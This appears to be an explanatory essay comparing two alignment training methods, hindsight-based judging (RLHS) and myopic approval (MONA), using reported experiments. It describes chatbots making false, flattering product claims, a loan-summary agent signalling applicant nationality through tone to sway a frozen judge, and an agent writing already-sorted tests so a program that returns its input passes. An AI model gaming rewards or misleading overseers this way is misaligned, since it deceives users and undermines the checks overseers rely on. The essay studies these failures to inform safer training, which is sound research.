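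Outcome bias can't explain the difference in true utility, because that measure depends only on what people bought. Ratings of the other chatbot didn't fall, so being asked twice doesn't seem to explain the fall in ratings here, though it might in the BITE trial.

Liang and colleagues tested 200 people and report p-values as low as $4 \times 10^{-9}$, but the evidence is narrower than those numbers suggest. Everyone in a given scenario dealt with the same prepared answers, so the study sampled each chatbot's behaviour in only ten situations. The hindsight-trained chatbot still did better across the individual scenarios, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke.

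The task also suits hindsight unusually well. The researchers told participants which feature they needed, nobody spent their own money, and participants learned clearly within minutes whether the purchase was a good one. The results of real advice are often mixed and delayed, and they often have several causes.

Moreover, the judge after the outcome knew a fact about the product that the judge before it didn't. Showing the judge the product data before the purchase might have exposed the same lies. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from waiting for consequences and how much from checking a claim.

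The evidence that the simulated judge resembles people is also weak. In a separate study, the model chose the same chatbot as the majority of 30 participants in all ten scenarios. That result is compatible with a true match rate as low as about 70%, and the majority choice doesn't show how much individuals disagreed.

### When forecasts fail and when outcomes fail

Farquhar and colleagues classify the flattery and false claims that RLHS targets as single-step reward hacking, and they concede that MONA doesn't prevent it. A chatbot trained with MONA is still rewarded for persuading its overseer that an answer is good, and it can make the claim about 8K resolution in a single answer. Farquhar and colleagues would give overseers better tools for checking such claims, and they expect this to be safer than hindsight for systems much more capable than people.

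The MONA paper's main evidence against judging in hindsight comes from another version of the loan task. This version kept MONA's short horizon but replaced the monitor's approval with a simulated outcome. A frozen model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the result of that decision became the summary's reward. The agent again learned to hint at the applicant's nationality through the summary's tone, because the tone affected the frozen model's decisions.

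This result is consistent with the shopping results because the outcomes measured different things. In the loan task, a decision scored well for matching a biased label, so the outcome rewarded the wrong behaviour. In the shopping task, the outcome showed whether customers got what they needed. Tone could sway a customer there too, but a bad purchase would lower the score.

Whether an outcome is trustworthy can depend on what the model did earlier. In Farquhar and colleagues' third task, a model writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. When asked to sort a list of numbers, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote ten tests that each used an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The program passed every test, so a judge who saw that result would have approved it. The problem would have appeared only later, for example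 when someone tried an unsorted list.

| | The outcome shows what people care about | The outcome can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge can forecast well** | Either design works, and hindsight allows strategies the judge didn't foresee | Reward the forecast, as in MONA |
| **The model can sway the forecast** | Show the consequences, as in RLHS | Neither design is enough |

Most current chatbots that give everyday advice belong in the lower left cell, provided someone eventually learns whether the advice was right. An agent that can edit its own tests, logs or sensors belongs in the right column. An agent that both wrote persuasive reports and controlled the evidence for them could fall in the lower right cell, which is the worst case.

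### Combining the two

One possible combination shows the judge simulated consequences of each step but passes no reward back from later steps. The frozen-model version of the loan task had this structure, and it failed because the outcome measure was wrong. The combination would therefore work only where hindsight is already trustworthy. It would still prevent an early step from earning credit by setting up a trick that only the trained model would carry out later.

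Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. They consider it safest for overseers to predict how they would finish the task themselves after the agent's step. The next safest method is to predict how useful the step will be if the agent continues, which they expect to be the right choice in many cases. Simulating the rest of the task with the overseer in control is less safe, because the agent might nudge the overseer into completing a trick without realizing it. Simulating it with the agent in control is the least safe and loses most of MONA's benefit.

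Another combination could use hindsight to teach people which confident claims tend to be false, by having them study how earlier advice turned out. They would then judge new steps without seeing the results. This would make their forecasts harder to sway while keeping the current step's outcome out of its reward.

Automating that judge is dangerous because a model trained to predict outcomes from steps is in effect a critic. If it predicts accurately, choosing the step with the highest predicted outcome leads to the same behaviour as ordinary reinforcement learning, including the tricks. In the loan task, such a model would learn that doubtful summaries of English applicants lead to high scores, and would approve them. So a person would need to see why a step deserves approval. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues tested whether people who have studied past outcomes can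 do this.
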